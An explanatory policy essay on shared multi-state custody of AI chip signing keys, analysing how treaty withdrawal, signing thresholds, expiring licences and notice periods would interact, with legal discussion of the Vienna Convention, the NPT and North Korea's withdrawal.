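# Treaty withdrawal and departing key holders in shared custody of AI chips

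## Shared control of AI chips and what it means to leave

Shared custody of AI chips is a proposed form of arms control in which several states jointly hold the cryptographic keys that control what advanced AI chips may run. These chips are the specialised processors used in large data centres to train and run AI models. Each chip would obey only rules with valid signatures from enough of the member states. No states have adopted such an arrangement. The subject so far consists of written proposals, some well-understood cryptography, a few simple models, and analogies with older treaties, chiefly those on nuclear weapons.

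States usually keep some right to leave the treaties they sign, so an agreement to share control of AI chips has to plan for withdrawal. This is harder than usual because a departing state may take with it a working part of the key and many chips that still depend on that key.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the fullest account of the idea. It proposes security hardware on AI chips ("flexHEGs") that enforces a set of rules, which member states could change only if all of them, or a large fraction, agreed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers an article-by-article draft treaty that does not involve key sharing. Under it, a council led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs. The treaty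 would gather any group of more than 16 top-end chips into monitored facilities and rely at first on inspectors with physical access, while the members work on tamper-resistant controls inside the chips.

### How a chip checks a signature

A governed chip is an AI chip built to obey rules set by signed firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) or signed licences. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It sees the data and instructions passing in and out and can block them. A sealed enclosure surrounds both the processor and the AI chip. If someone breaks in, the device wipes its secrets and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

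The check is ordinary public-key cryptography. A signing key is a secret number that lets its holder sign files. Anyone with the matching public key can verify a signature but cannot forge one. Personal computers already use this method to reject firmware that the manufacturer did not sign, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chip licensing as closely related. Intel already sells licences that unlock some processor features.

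A governed chip would store a trusted-key list, the public keys whose signatures it accepts, in memory that its owner cannot alter. When an update arrives, the guarantee processor computes a short digest of the file, checks the signature on that digest against the list, and installs the new rules only if the signature is valid. A licence works similarly. It is a small signed file that permits one chip to do a stated amount of work. It names the chip so that the owner cannot use it on another, and it carries a serial number so that the owner cannot use it twice.

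All of these files reach the chip through its owner, so an owner who expects a "stop" message can block it. Petrie and colleagues therefore conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. Each update or licence would have an authorisation lifetime, three months in their example, after which the chip needs a new signature. Without one, the chip either locks or falls back to baseline rules, a restricted mode that still allows some computing. So the key holders' only reliable way to control a chip already in someone else's data centre is to withhold the next signature.

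### Two ways to share the signing power

If one government held the signing key, it could shut down every other member's AI industry by not signing. A neutral body could hold the key instead, but Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust with it. The remaining option is to divide the signing power, which can be done in two basic ways.

In the first, each state has its own signing key and the chip counts signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode for this. The chip goes through the signatures attached to an update, skips any signer not on its list and any duplicate, checks the rest, and accepts the update once it has found *k* valid signatures from the *n* listed states.

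The second design comes from general cryptography. A single signing key exists only as key shares, one per state, and any number of shares below a set threshold is useless. Holders who meet the threshold can jointly produce one ordinary signature without assembling the key in one place. The chip stores one public key and checks one signature.

The two designs would look much alike to the chip's owner, but they differ when membership changes. With separate keys, removing a state means installing a new list of trusted keys on every chip. Petrie and Aarne let an update change who may approve later updates, but that update must itself collect enough signatures under the old rules. With a split key, the chips can stay as they are while the holders carry out a re-sharing, which divides the same secret key into new shares for a new set of holders. Separate keys also leave a record of which states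 approved a rule, whereas a jointly produced signature usually doesn't show who took part.

### Thresholds and vetoes

The threshold is the number of holders who must take part to produce a signature. Suppose five states, A to E, share the signing power. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of them can sign, while a 5-of-5 rule requires unanimity and so gives each state a veto. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block a signature. The table shows what happens if E leaves before anyone cancels its key or share.

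| Rule | Refusals that block a signature | What A to D need once E stops signing | Partners E needs to sign something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | any three of the four | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | all four | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | they cannot sign at all | 4 |

A low signing threshold lets the remaining parties continue without E, but it also means E needs fewer partners to produce a valid signature. If every party must sign, E cannot produce a valid signature without all the others, but it can block them by not signing.

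Aarne and Petrie expect the major powers to insist on a veto, because under majority voting the others could combine against one of them, for instance by approving a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by that state. With vetoes, however, new rules must wait until the member least worried about the risk agrees. In their basic configuration, every approver must sign new rules, but a smaller number, perhaps a majority and in the simplest case only one, can renew existing rules. That prevents a deadlock from shutting down all the chips. Requiring only one signature for renewal looks dangerous if a state might leave, because a state that left with a key that still worked could keep renewing the last agreed rules for its own chips indefinitely.

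### How mature the hardware is

Most of this hardware does not exist yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rated cryptographic control shared among several parties as speculative, with no prototype. Its open problems include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, and what to do when a signatory stops responding, which is the exit problem in its simplest form. Off-switches built into chips and remote disabling by withholding licences are rated one step closer to deployable, as plausible ideas that still need research. Ansari also rated remote disabling as speculative on political grounds, because many states would refuse to give anyone that leverage.

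Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take 4 more years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in governance hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Changing the firmware on existing chips would be quicker but weaker, since an attacker with physical access to a poorly protected chip can disturb its voltage during the signature check and make a false signature pass.

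Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sound more confident. They compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which four include kill-switches and three include expiring licences enforced by firmware. They judge that members could already prevent violations inside monitored facilities, because in the worst case someone can cut the power to the building. The weak point in their analysis is finding hidden facilities, which becomes intractable as the computing needed for a violation falls. But their assessment leaves out legal and sovereignty problems, and it assumes that inspectors are still present, when a departing state can send them home. Ansari's lower ratings therefore seem the better guide to exit, since only controls inside the chip would keep working after the inspectors had left.

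Governments and companies are introducing much more modest controls. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia said around 1 December that it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", although a congressman says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could implement them. These controls involve only one country and its firms, with no shared key. Between governments, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the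 two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which is far short of joint custody.

### Three ways out

A state can stop complying in three ways, and the safeguards that work against one may do little against another.

- **Lawful withdrawal.** The state announces that it is leaving, waits out a notice period (the time between the announcement and its legal effect), and is then free of its obligations.
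- **Open breach.** The state remains a party but visibly breaks the rules, for example by expelling inspectors or forcing open the enclosures around its chips.
- **Covert cheating.** The state claims to comply while it tampers with chips in secret, or reports some as lost and moves them to a hidden site.

Hardware designers make a similar distinction. O'Gara and colleagues use a scheme that separates attackers who will spend heavily but want to avoid being caught from attackers who do not care who finds out. Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for tampering to leave evidence when the attacker is secretive. Stopping an open attacker requires an enclosure that disables the chip before the attacker gets control of it, which is much harder to build.

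Ansari argues that the right standard for governance hardware is evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections. On this argument, a national laboratory could defeat the protections on individual chips, but doing so for thousands of them is economically implausible, and the attempt would leave traces. This standard works reasonably well against cheating but is less convincing for withdrawal, because a state that has lawfully withdrawn has nothing left to hide, and the remaining parties learn little from a broken seal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own draft. The methods that detect secret violations do not prevent open ones, for which they fall back on sanctions and, if necessary, on disrupting the offender's AI programme.

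The three can also be combined. A state might cheat quietly until it had learned to bypass its own chips, and only then give notice of withdrawal. In that case, the others would fear a breakout, a rapid move to forbidden AI development before they could respond.

### Why leaving is different here

When a state leaves an ordinary arms control treaty, it is no longer bound by its promises to the other members. A treaty about chips can work the same way. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would restrict exports of the most advanced chips to states outside it. A state that left would find it harder to buy new chips, but the export rules would not stop the chips it already had from working.

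Governed chips would keep enforcing the existing rules even if their owner's government decided to leave the agreement. Aarne and Petrie count this among the main advantages of their scheme. Because no member can change the rules alone, none can abandon the agreement suddenly. A state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually by making ungoverned chips, but the other members would have time to react.

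If a state has given notice or already left, the remaining parties may also be able to switch off its chips by letting the chips' authorisations expire. The nuclear comparison fails here because, as Ansari observes, the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and cannot disable a reactor remotely.

The departing state may have similar power over the others. If its signature is required for every renewal, its refusal stops their chips as well as its own. Aarne and Petrie describe a bad case in which a state secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips, then refuses to sign, so everyone else's chips stop working. Elsewhere they suggest that rival blocs' ability to disable much of each other's computing could be stabilizing, because it would give a state that was falling behind some leverage over the leader. Which outcome is more likely depends heavily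 on the threshold and on how quickly the others can cancel the departing state's part of the key.

A state's exit raises three matters. The first is its legal status, meaning when its obligations end and what it still owes until then. The second is its key share or separate signing key, which keeps working until someone makes it useless. The third is whether the governed chips on its soil run, lock or drop to baseline rules. These matters are not necessarily settled at the same time. A state could have left legally while its share still works, or lose its share during its notice period. Only the legal part has a long record of practice, in the withdrawal clauses of existing treaties.

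## Withdrawal clauses and notice periods

Most treaties have a clause on how to leave them. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a 2016 book on treaty design by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, finds that the average agreement in a random sample of those registered with the United Nations contains a withdrawal provision. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement about how treaties work, sets the default rules for treaties without one. Britain's foreign ministry publishes the official British text of the convention (FCDO, 1980).

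### The default rules

Article 54 of the Convention lets a state leave a treaty by following the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit terms, Article 56 presumes that no state may leave. A state can overcome that presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. It must then give at least twelve months' notice.

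It is unclear which treaties imply such a right. Zuccari (2026) notes in *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal* that Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the UN on treaty law in the 1960s, included military alliances and treaties that set up international organisations. In practice, the organisations have resisted withdrawal. When Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving the United Nations, the UN never treated this as a withdrawal, and Indonesia later needed only to make a declaration to return. A custody treaty would be partly an arms control agreement and partly an international organisation, so without an exit clause its members could argue for a long time about whether anyone may leave.

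A state with no other way out of a treaty might plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. The plea can succeed only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Legal scholars disagree about whether the rule is valid and usable in practice (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016, *Exit Clauses*). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that the plea could succeed for a treaty capping AI training if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But negotiators would almost certainly foresee that possibility, which would probably defeat the plea.

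The procedure could also take more than two years, which is far too long for a dispute about frontier AI. The state must notify the other parties of its reasons and normally wait three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties have twelve months to settle the dispute. After that, any of them can start conciliation before a commission, which has a further twelve months to report. Its conclusions are not binding.

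Under Article 70, withdrawal releases a state from further performance only from the date it takes effect, so the state must comply fully until its notice period ends. Rights, obligations and legal situations that arose from carrying out the treaty survive, so a state still answers for breaches it committed as a member. The treaty can provide otherwise, so drafters can write duties that outlast membership, and in a custody treaty they would need to. For example, it is arguable whether a duty to keep the agreed firmware on chips bought during membership would survive without express wording.

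Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty allows partial withdrawal, so a member could not give up joint signing and keep its privileged access to new chips. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. A custody treaty with a 5-of-5 threshold could therefore remain legally in force after one state left, although the other four could no longer sign anything.

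The twelve-month default notice period is weak. Zuccari found that states often withdraw with immediate effect when a treaty has no exit clause, and the UN commission that drafted the Convention did not regard the twelve months as existing customary law. When a treaty has an exit clause, states mostly respect its notice period. Huysmans and Crombez cite Koremenos's finding that notice periods differ from twelve months in more than half of her sample. A custody treaty should clearly set its own notice period.

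### The exit clause in the nuclear treaty

The AI drafts borrow much of their exit language from nuclear arms control, and in particular from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Joyner, in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, quotes the clause, Article X(1), in full. It has four main elements:

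- **A sovereign right.** Each party may withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". It does not need anyone's permission.
- **A test.** The party must decide that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests.
- **Notice.** It must notify all other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance.
- **Reasons.** The notice must include a statement of the events.

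The main legal dispute is over who judges whether the events were extraordinary enough. Joyner argues that only the departing state does, because the right applies if the state "decides" that such events have occurred, and its statement need only cover events it "regards" as having jeopardised its interests. The one limit is the general duty of good faith, which rules out pretexts. Other states and the Security Council can criticise the state's reasons but cannot overrule them.

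As evidence from practice, Joyner cites the 2002 US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences and had an almost identical test for withdrawal. President Bush pointed to a changed world and the need for better defences, without naming a specific extraordinary event. No state, including Russia, challenged the legal validity of those reasons.

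Joyner also regards giving notice and stating reasons as duties rather than conditions of withdrawal. In his view, a state that fails to notify some of the parties, or explains its reasons badly, has broken the treaty and may owe reparation, but it has still left. This matters for North Korea's exit in 2003, which some states still refuse to recognise.

In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) argue that the right is more limited. Bunn had served on the US delegation that negotiated the NPT. Their argument rests on what the negotiators added to the withdrawal clause of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which required notice only to the other parties and no statement of reasons. In 1968 Brazil objected that the new wording would restrict withdrawal, and the Soviet representative defended it by citing the Security Council's responsibility for international peace.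 Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the three months' notice was meant to give the Council time to consult, gather information and negotiate a response. The Council could then delay or stop the withdrawal, or make the state give up nuclear material acquired as a member.

Joyner's reading is more convincing on the text alone, because nothing in the article makes withdrawal depend on approval. But the Council's power to act against threats to peace comes from the UN Charter, so a state could leave the NPT lawfully and still face a binding order. It is hard to get the Council to agree on one. Bunn and Rhinelander acknowledge that it failed to act effectively over North Korea's withdrawal notices in 1993 and 2003, apparently because its permanent members were divided. This problem would be worse under a custody treaty, because the United States and China would probably both be key holders and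 each could veto a resolution against itself.

In 2004 Germany proposed tightening the rule so that a state accused of violating the NPT could not withdraw while the accusation stood. France proposed that a departing state lose the use of nuclear materials and equipment it had acquired as a member. The parties did not reach consensus on either proposal, but both would be relevant to a treaty about chips.

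### What the AI drafts provide

Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, that bans AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. Scher and colleagues cover withdrawal in Article XV of their draft, and Finke recommends withdrawal terms without drafting a full treaty. None of the three proposals includes shared keys, although Scher and colleagues mention, as an optional addition, chip licences that need several states' approval. The table compares the proposals' withdrawal terms with those of the NPT.

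| Text | Notice period | Who receives notice | Duties attached to leaving | Position after exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | all parties and the UN Security Council | state the extraordinary events | not specified |
| Miotti and Wasil | 6 months | the UN Secretary-General | state the extraordinary events | not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | the treaty's technical body | remove or permanently disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, under supervision | other states may still act against dangerous AI work, by force as a last resort |
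| Finke | 4 months | not specified | not specified | not specified |

All three AI texts keep the "extraordinary events" test. If Joyner is right about the NPT, the departing state would decide for itself whether it meets the test, so the test would do little to stop a determined state from leaving. The notice period and the duties attached to it matter more.

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest withdrawal duties. They say these duties exceed any they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses, and they justify them by the danger that one state's exit could start a race. The twelve-month notice period is meant to give the departing state time to show that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

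But Article XV does not make withdrawal conditional on carrying out these duties. A state that refused to give up its chips would be in breach during the notice period, yet on Joyner's reasoning its withdrawal would still take effect after twelve months. Drafters could prevent this by pausing the notice period until the technical body certified that the work was complete. However, the states controlling that body could then keep a member in indefinitely, and a state that expected this might never sign.

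### Where the four-month figure comes from

Finke starts with the case where a member would have the best reason to leave. A state outside the treaty, previously far behind, has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members should be free to respond in time to stay ahead, so the notice period should be no longer than the construction time.

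To estimate the construction time, Finke assumes that the treaty's limit is roughly what one US data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre took around 4 months. The recommendation is based on the shorter figure.

Finke then compares this four-month notice period with those in the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). It is at the 28th percentile, so about seven in ten have longer periods. Four months is less unusual in arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention and New START, the 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, have three-month periods, like the NPT. (Finke's appendix wrongly lists the NPT's period as six months.) The ABM Treaty had a six-month period,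 and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a twelve-month one.

The calculation depends on the members noticing the construction at once. If they discovered it two months late, a four-month build would finish two months before their notice expired. Finke also warns that data centres may become quicker to build, and assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power.

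A larger problem for shared custody is that Finke deliberately assumes members cannot halt one another's AI development. The four months are therefore an estimate of how long a member can safely wait before it is free to compete with an outsider. They include no time for the remaining parties to remove a key share or deal with the departing state's chips. The departing state would also gain little from legal freedom if its chips still needed signatures from the others.

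Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly because a state outside the treaty might catch up. If no such state existed, Finke would leave the clause out, citing the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and the controversial exits from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The naval treaty is a poor precedent for omitting the clause, because any party could end it after a minimum term by giving two years' notice, as Japan did in the 1930s.

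Leaving out the withdrawal clause would probably be a mistake even without a rival outside the treaty. A member that no longer trusted the others could rely only on the uncertain defaults in Articles 56 and 62, and might decide that breaking the treaty was simpler. Finke recognises more generally that states are more likely to violate agreements that leave them too little sovereignty. The fixed five-year term in Finke's proposal would reduce the problem because a dissatisfied state could wait for it to end, but five years is a long time in AI.

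### What more notice buys

The usual argument for long notice periods is that they prevent sudden, opportunistic exits. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises this argument and adds that a right to withdraw works as insurance, because states join more readily if they know they can leave when others do or when circumstances change.

A long notice period also gives a country's politics time to change. The Paris climate agreement bars withdrawal for the first three years and then requires a year's notice. The US government announced in June 2017 that it would leave, but its exit could not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election. The new president brought the country back in after only 107 days. The US gave notice again four years later, so the delay did not permanently settle whether it would stay.

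In a custody arrangement, the remaining parties would use the notice period to re-share the key or to install a new trusted-key list on every governed chip. They would also have to agree on a new threshold, which may well take longer than the technical work. Inspectors could stay in the departing state's data centres during this period, because the state would still be a party.

The departing state can also use the notice period to prepare. It could recruit engineers, order chips from suppliers outside the arrangement and plan a breakout for the day its obligations end, and much of this might not violate the treaty. But a state planning a breakout can do most of these things quietly before giving notice. Long notice mainly lets it prepare in the open, where the other states can watch. Long notice therefore seems worth the risk if the departing state loses most of its power over the keys early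 in the period. If it keeps a veto throughout, a year's notice lets it obstruct the others for a year.

The number of renewals a departing state needs during its notice period also depends on how long each authorisation lasts. With the three-month lifetime that Petrie and colleagues use as an example, the state's chips would need about four renewals during a twelve-month notice period, and one or two during a four-month period. The remaining parties could insist on an inspection before each renewal. The final renewals should expire on the exit date, because a three-month renewal issued on the last day of notice would keep the chips running for three months after the state had legally left.

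Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the withdrawal takes effect, but Zuccari notes that this is not a rule of customary law and that states have contested it. During Brexit, for example, the Council of the European Union argued that Britain could revoke its notice only with the European Council's unanimous agreement, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that Britain could do so alone. Many African treaties avoid this dispute by expressly granting a right to revoke. A custody treaty would also have to specify whether a state that revokes its notice after the others have removed its key share gets a new one. If it always did, a state could give notice and revoke it repeatedly, forcing the others to reorganise their keys each time.

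### War and suspension

Some treaties prevent states from leaving during a war. Zuccari notes that under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, a withdrawal has no effect while the departing state is involved in an armed conflict. Finke notes a similar rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, also has such a rule and a six-month notice period, and recent events have made both relevant.

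Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice under the Ottawa Convention on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. None of them was at war, so each withdrawal took effect six months later, the first on 27 December 2025 and the last on 20 February 2026. The notice period delayed these exits but did not prevent any of them. A notice of withdrawal by Ukraine would have had no effect until its war with Russia ended. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the convention's operation, although the convention has no suspension clause.

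A bar on withdrawal during wartime would keep a state bound by a custody treaty when the other members most feared a breakout. But if membership carried signing rights, the bar would also leave a working key share, and perhaps a veto, with a state that might be fighting another key holder. It makes sense only if the treaty can take away a state's signing rights while keeping its obligations in force.

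A state can also avoid a withdrawal clause by suspending the treaty. The Vienna Convention permits suspension if the treaty allows it or all the parties consent, and in some cases after a serious breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. During a valid suspension, Article 72 releases the states concerned from performing the treaty towards one another. Their other legal relations under the treaty continue, and they must not obstruct its resumption.

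Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation in New START. Finke records that Russia accused the United States of not complying with the treaty. Withdrawal would have required three months' notice. By calling its decision a suspension, Russia stopped participating at once and remained a party until the treaty expired in 2026.

A key holder could suspend its participation unilaterally by refusing to sign while keeping its seat and its key share. If it destroyed the share or replaced the firmware on its chips, the other states could argue that it was obstructing the treaty's resumption. But they could not remove the share on the ground that the state had left. A custody treaty should either forbid unilateral suspension or treat it as notice of withdrawal.

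### What a custody clause has to add

Ordinary withdrawal clauses do not cover voting and signing during the notice period, because the treaties rarely give members anything like a key. By default, the departing state remains a full member until the notice period ends. It could vote on the response to its own exit, approve new rules it would never have to follow, or block renewals for everyone else.

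If a withdrawing state lost all its rights on the day it gave notice, the remaining parties could refuse to renew its chips while it still owed them full compliance. A state that expected this would have good reason to hide its plans. A reasonable compromise would be to end its vote on new rules and membership as soon as it gives notice, and take its signature out of the count for other states' renewals. In return, the remaining parties would have to keep renewing its chips under the existing rules until the exit date, as long as it admitted inspectors.

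The clause must also require the departing state to help with re-sharing, or to sign the new trusted-key list if each state has its own key. This matters most under a 5-of-5 threshold, where the others cannot make either change without the departing state. It should have to do this early in the notice period, while it is still a party and the others can still offer it something in return. But a legal duty cannot force a state to use its key share, so if every member can veto its own removal, the treaty depends on the departing state's goodwill.

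Finally, the treaty has to specify when a member's conduct counts as withdrawal. Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a state can withdraw only under the treaty's own terms or the Convention's rules, so a member that expels inspectors and stops signing with its key remains a party. Article 60 allows the other parties to suspend or terminate the treaty in their relations with a state that commits a serious breach, but only if they all agree. One sympathetic member could therefore block them. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, but this is of little use when a single joint key controls the chips.

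The same article lets a treaty set its own rules for breach. A custody treaty could list the acts for which a state would lose its signing rights, such as missing a set number of renewals, opening the enclosures around its chips or refusing to take part in a re-sharing. It would need a short grace period, because a state might miss a signature after a cyberattack or a change of government. It should not treat these acts as a completed withdrawal, because a state could then escape its obligations faster by breaking the treaty than by giving notice.

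## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea was the first state to announce that it was leaving the NPT. Its case combines all three ways out of a treaty, because it first cheated on its inspection duties, then broke them openly, and then announced its withdrawal. It kept its nuclear plants and fuel throughout. More than twenty years later, the other parties have not settled whether it legally left.

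### The first notice, 1993

North Korea grudgingly joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of help with nuclear research (du Preez and Potter, 2003, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*). Members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. North Korea put this off until 1992.

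The first inspections led almost at once to a dispute. Bunn and Timerbaev, an American and a Soviet negotiator of the treaty, give the main legal account in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). They report that inspectors at the Yongbyon nuclear complex found evidence that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded special inspections at two further sites there, and North Korea refused.

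On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT. It cited Team Spirit, a joint military exercise by American and South Korean forces, and the alleged bias of the IAEA's inspectors. It then opened direct talks with the United States. On 11 June, one day before the notice would have taken effect, it announced that it was suspending its withdrawal.

North Korea did not say it was cancelling its withdrawal notice. For the next decade it claimed a special status under the treaty, which in its view obliged it to accept only some inspections. Talks with the United States produced the Agreed Framework of 1994, in which North Korea promised to stop producing weapons-grade material and eventually dismantle the facilities that made it. In return, the United States promised heavy fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

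The 1993 suspension of North Korea's withdrawal resulted from talks alone. Bunn and Timerbaev credit it partly to a visit by former US president Jimmy Carter, when Washington was considering an attack, but Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994, a year later. The threat of force was therefore part of the crisis that led to the Agreed Framework.

### The second notice, 2003

In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb, which the plutonium freeze did not cover. North Korean officials reportedly admitted this, then later denied having admitted it. The Agreed Framework then collapsed. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out.

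North Korea expelled the inspectors before it gave notice of withdrawal in January. Some accounts, including du Preez and Potter's and Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, place the expulsion after the notice. But du Preez and Potter also record that on 6 January, before the notice, the IAEA's board called on North Korea to readmit inspectors. Monitoring therefore ended through an open breach while North Korea was indisputably still a party to the treaty.

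On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT, effective the next day. It argued that all but one day of the three-month notice period had already run in 1993, before it suspended its withdrawal. The announcement can be read in three ways.

| Reading of the January 2003 letter | Date of exit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It resumed the 1993 notice (North Korea's claim) | 11 January 2003 | the other parties had one day to respond to ten-year-old reasons |
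| It was a new notice (the common view) | 10 April 2003 | North Korea denied that it needed to give one |
| It was not a valid withdrawal | none | no body has ruled the withdrawal invalid |

North Korea's claim that it could resume a suspended notice is weak. The NPT does not mention suspending a notice. General treaty law allows a state to revoke one, but a revoked notice cannot be resumed. If a state could pause its notice and resume it later, it could use up most of the period in a quiet year and leave overnight in a crisis, when the other parties most needed the time.

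Bunn and Timerbaev also object that if North Korea was relying on its 1993 notice, it had to rely on the reasons in that notice. Those reasons were weak even in 1993. American and South Korean forces had held joint exercises many times before, the exercises did not involve nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. In its January 2003 letter, North Korea complained instead that President Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and was targeting it for a pre-emptive strike. Those grievances were current, but they could support only a new notice, which needed a full three months to take effect.

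The dispute over the single day soon lost most of its practical importance. Bunn and Timerbaev acknowledge that if the 2003 letter is treated as a new notice, the three months run from 10 January. Du Preez and Potter, writing in the week the period ended, called 10 April the generally held date for the withdrawal to take effect.

The remaining question was whether North Korea's reasons were good enough. Bunn and Timerbaev think they were inadequate in both years. Joyner reads the treaty as letting the departing state judge its own reasons. On this reading, a defective notice breaches the treaty but does not prevent the exit. The April date seems the most defensible on either view, because Bunn and Timerbaev rely on the Security Council to remedy a bad withdrawal, and the Council took no action before the three months ended.

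### A state neither in nor out

The NPT's parties have never collectively accepted April or any other date for the withdrawal, and the treaty has no body with the power to rule on membership. The United States, Russia and Britain are its depositaries, the governments that keep the official record of who has joined. Du Preez and Potter noted that the three depositaries had issued no statement on the matter.

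Later descriptions differ on whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. In 2005 the G8, a group of eight large economies that then included Russia, called on North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which Bunn and Timerbaev took to imply that it was still a member. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, a report on the treaty's 2026 review conference, says that other parties do not recognise the exit as legally valid. Ford, who ran non-proliferation policy at the US State Department until January 2021, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that it has never been completely clear whether the parties agree that North Korea fully withdrew. Ford's more cautious account is probably closer to the truth, because many governments have objected to the exit but the parties have never jointly decided the question.

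Ford writes that the organisers of the review conferences kept North Korea's name plate behind the chair's desk. Displaying it would have signalled that North Korea was still a party to the treaty, and throwing it away would have signalled that its withdrawal had taken effect.

The same ambiguity appears in the official count of parties. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the number of parties to the NPT at 191. That total must include North Korea, because the UN has 193 members, of which four (India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan) never joined the treaty, and two parties (the Holy See and Palestine) are not UN members.

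The other parties have reasons to leave open whether North Korea is still a member. If they accepted the withdrawal, they would confirm that a state can break the treaty and then leave it, keeping what it gained. If they insisted that North Korea was still a member, it would be entitled to a seat at conferences that decide by consensus, where it could block any decision about itself.

In a statement published on 7 May 2026, during the review conference, North Korea's UN ambassador said the treaty does not bind the country "under any circumstances whatsoever" (AFP, *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2026). The ambassador added that the country's constitution now records its status as a nuclear-armed state. By then North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests, and outsiders believed it had dozens of warheads.

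### What ended with membership

The IAEA's right to inspect North Korea came from the safeguards agreement, which under its Article 26 applied only while North Korea was a party to the NPT. When North Korea resigned from the IAEA in June 1994, the agreement stayed in force because North Korea was still a party to the NPT. If North Korea left the NPT on 10 April 2003, the right to inspect ended the same day.

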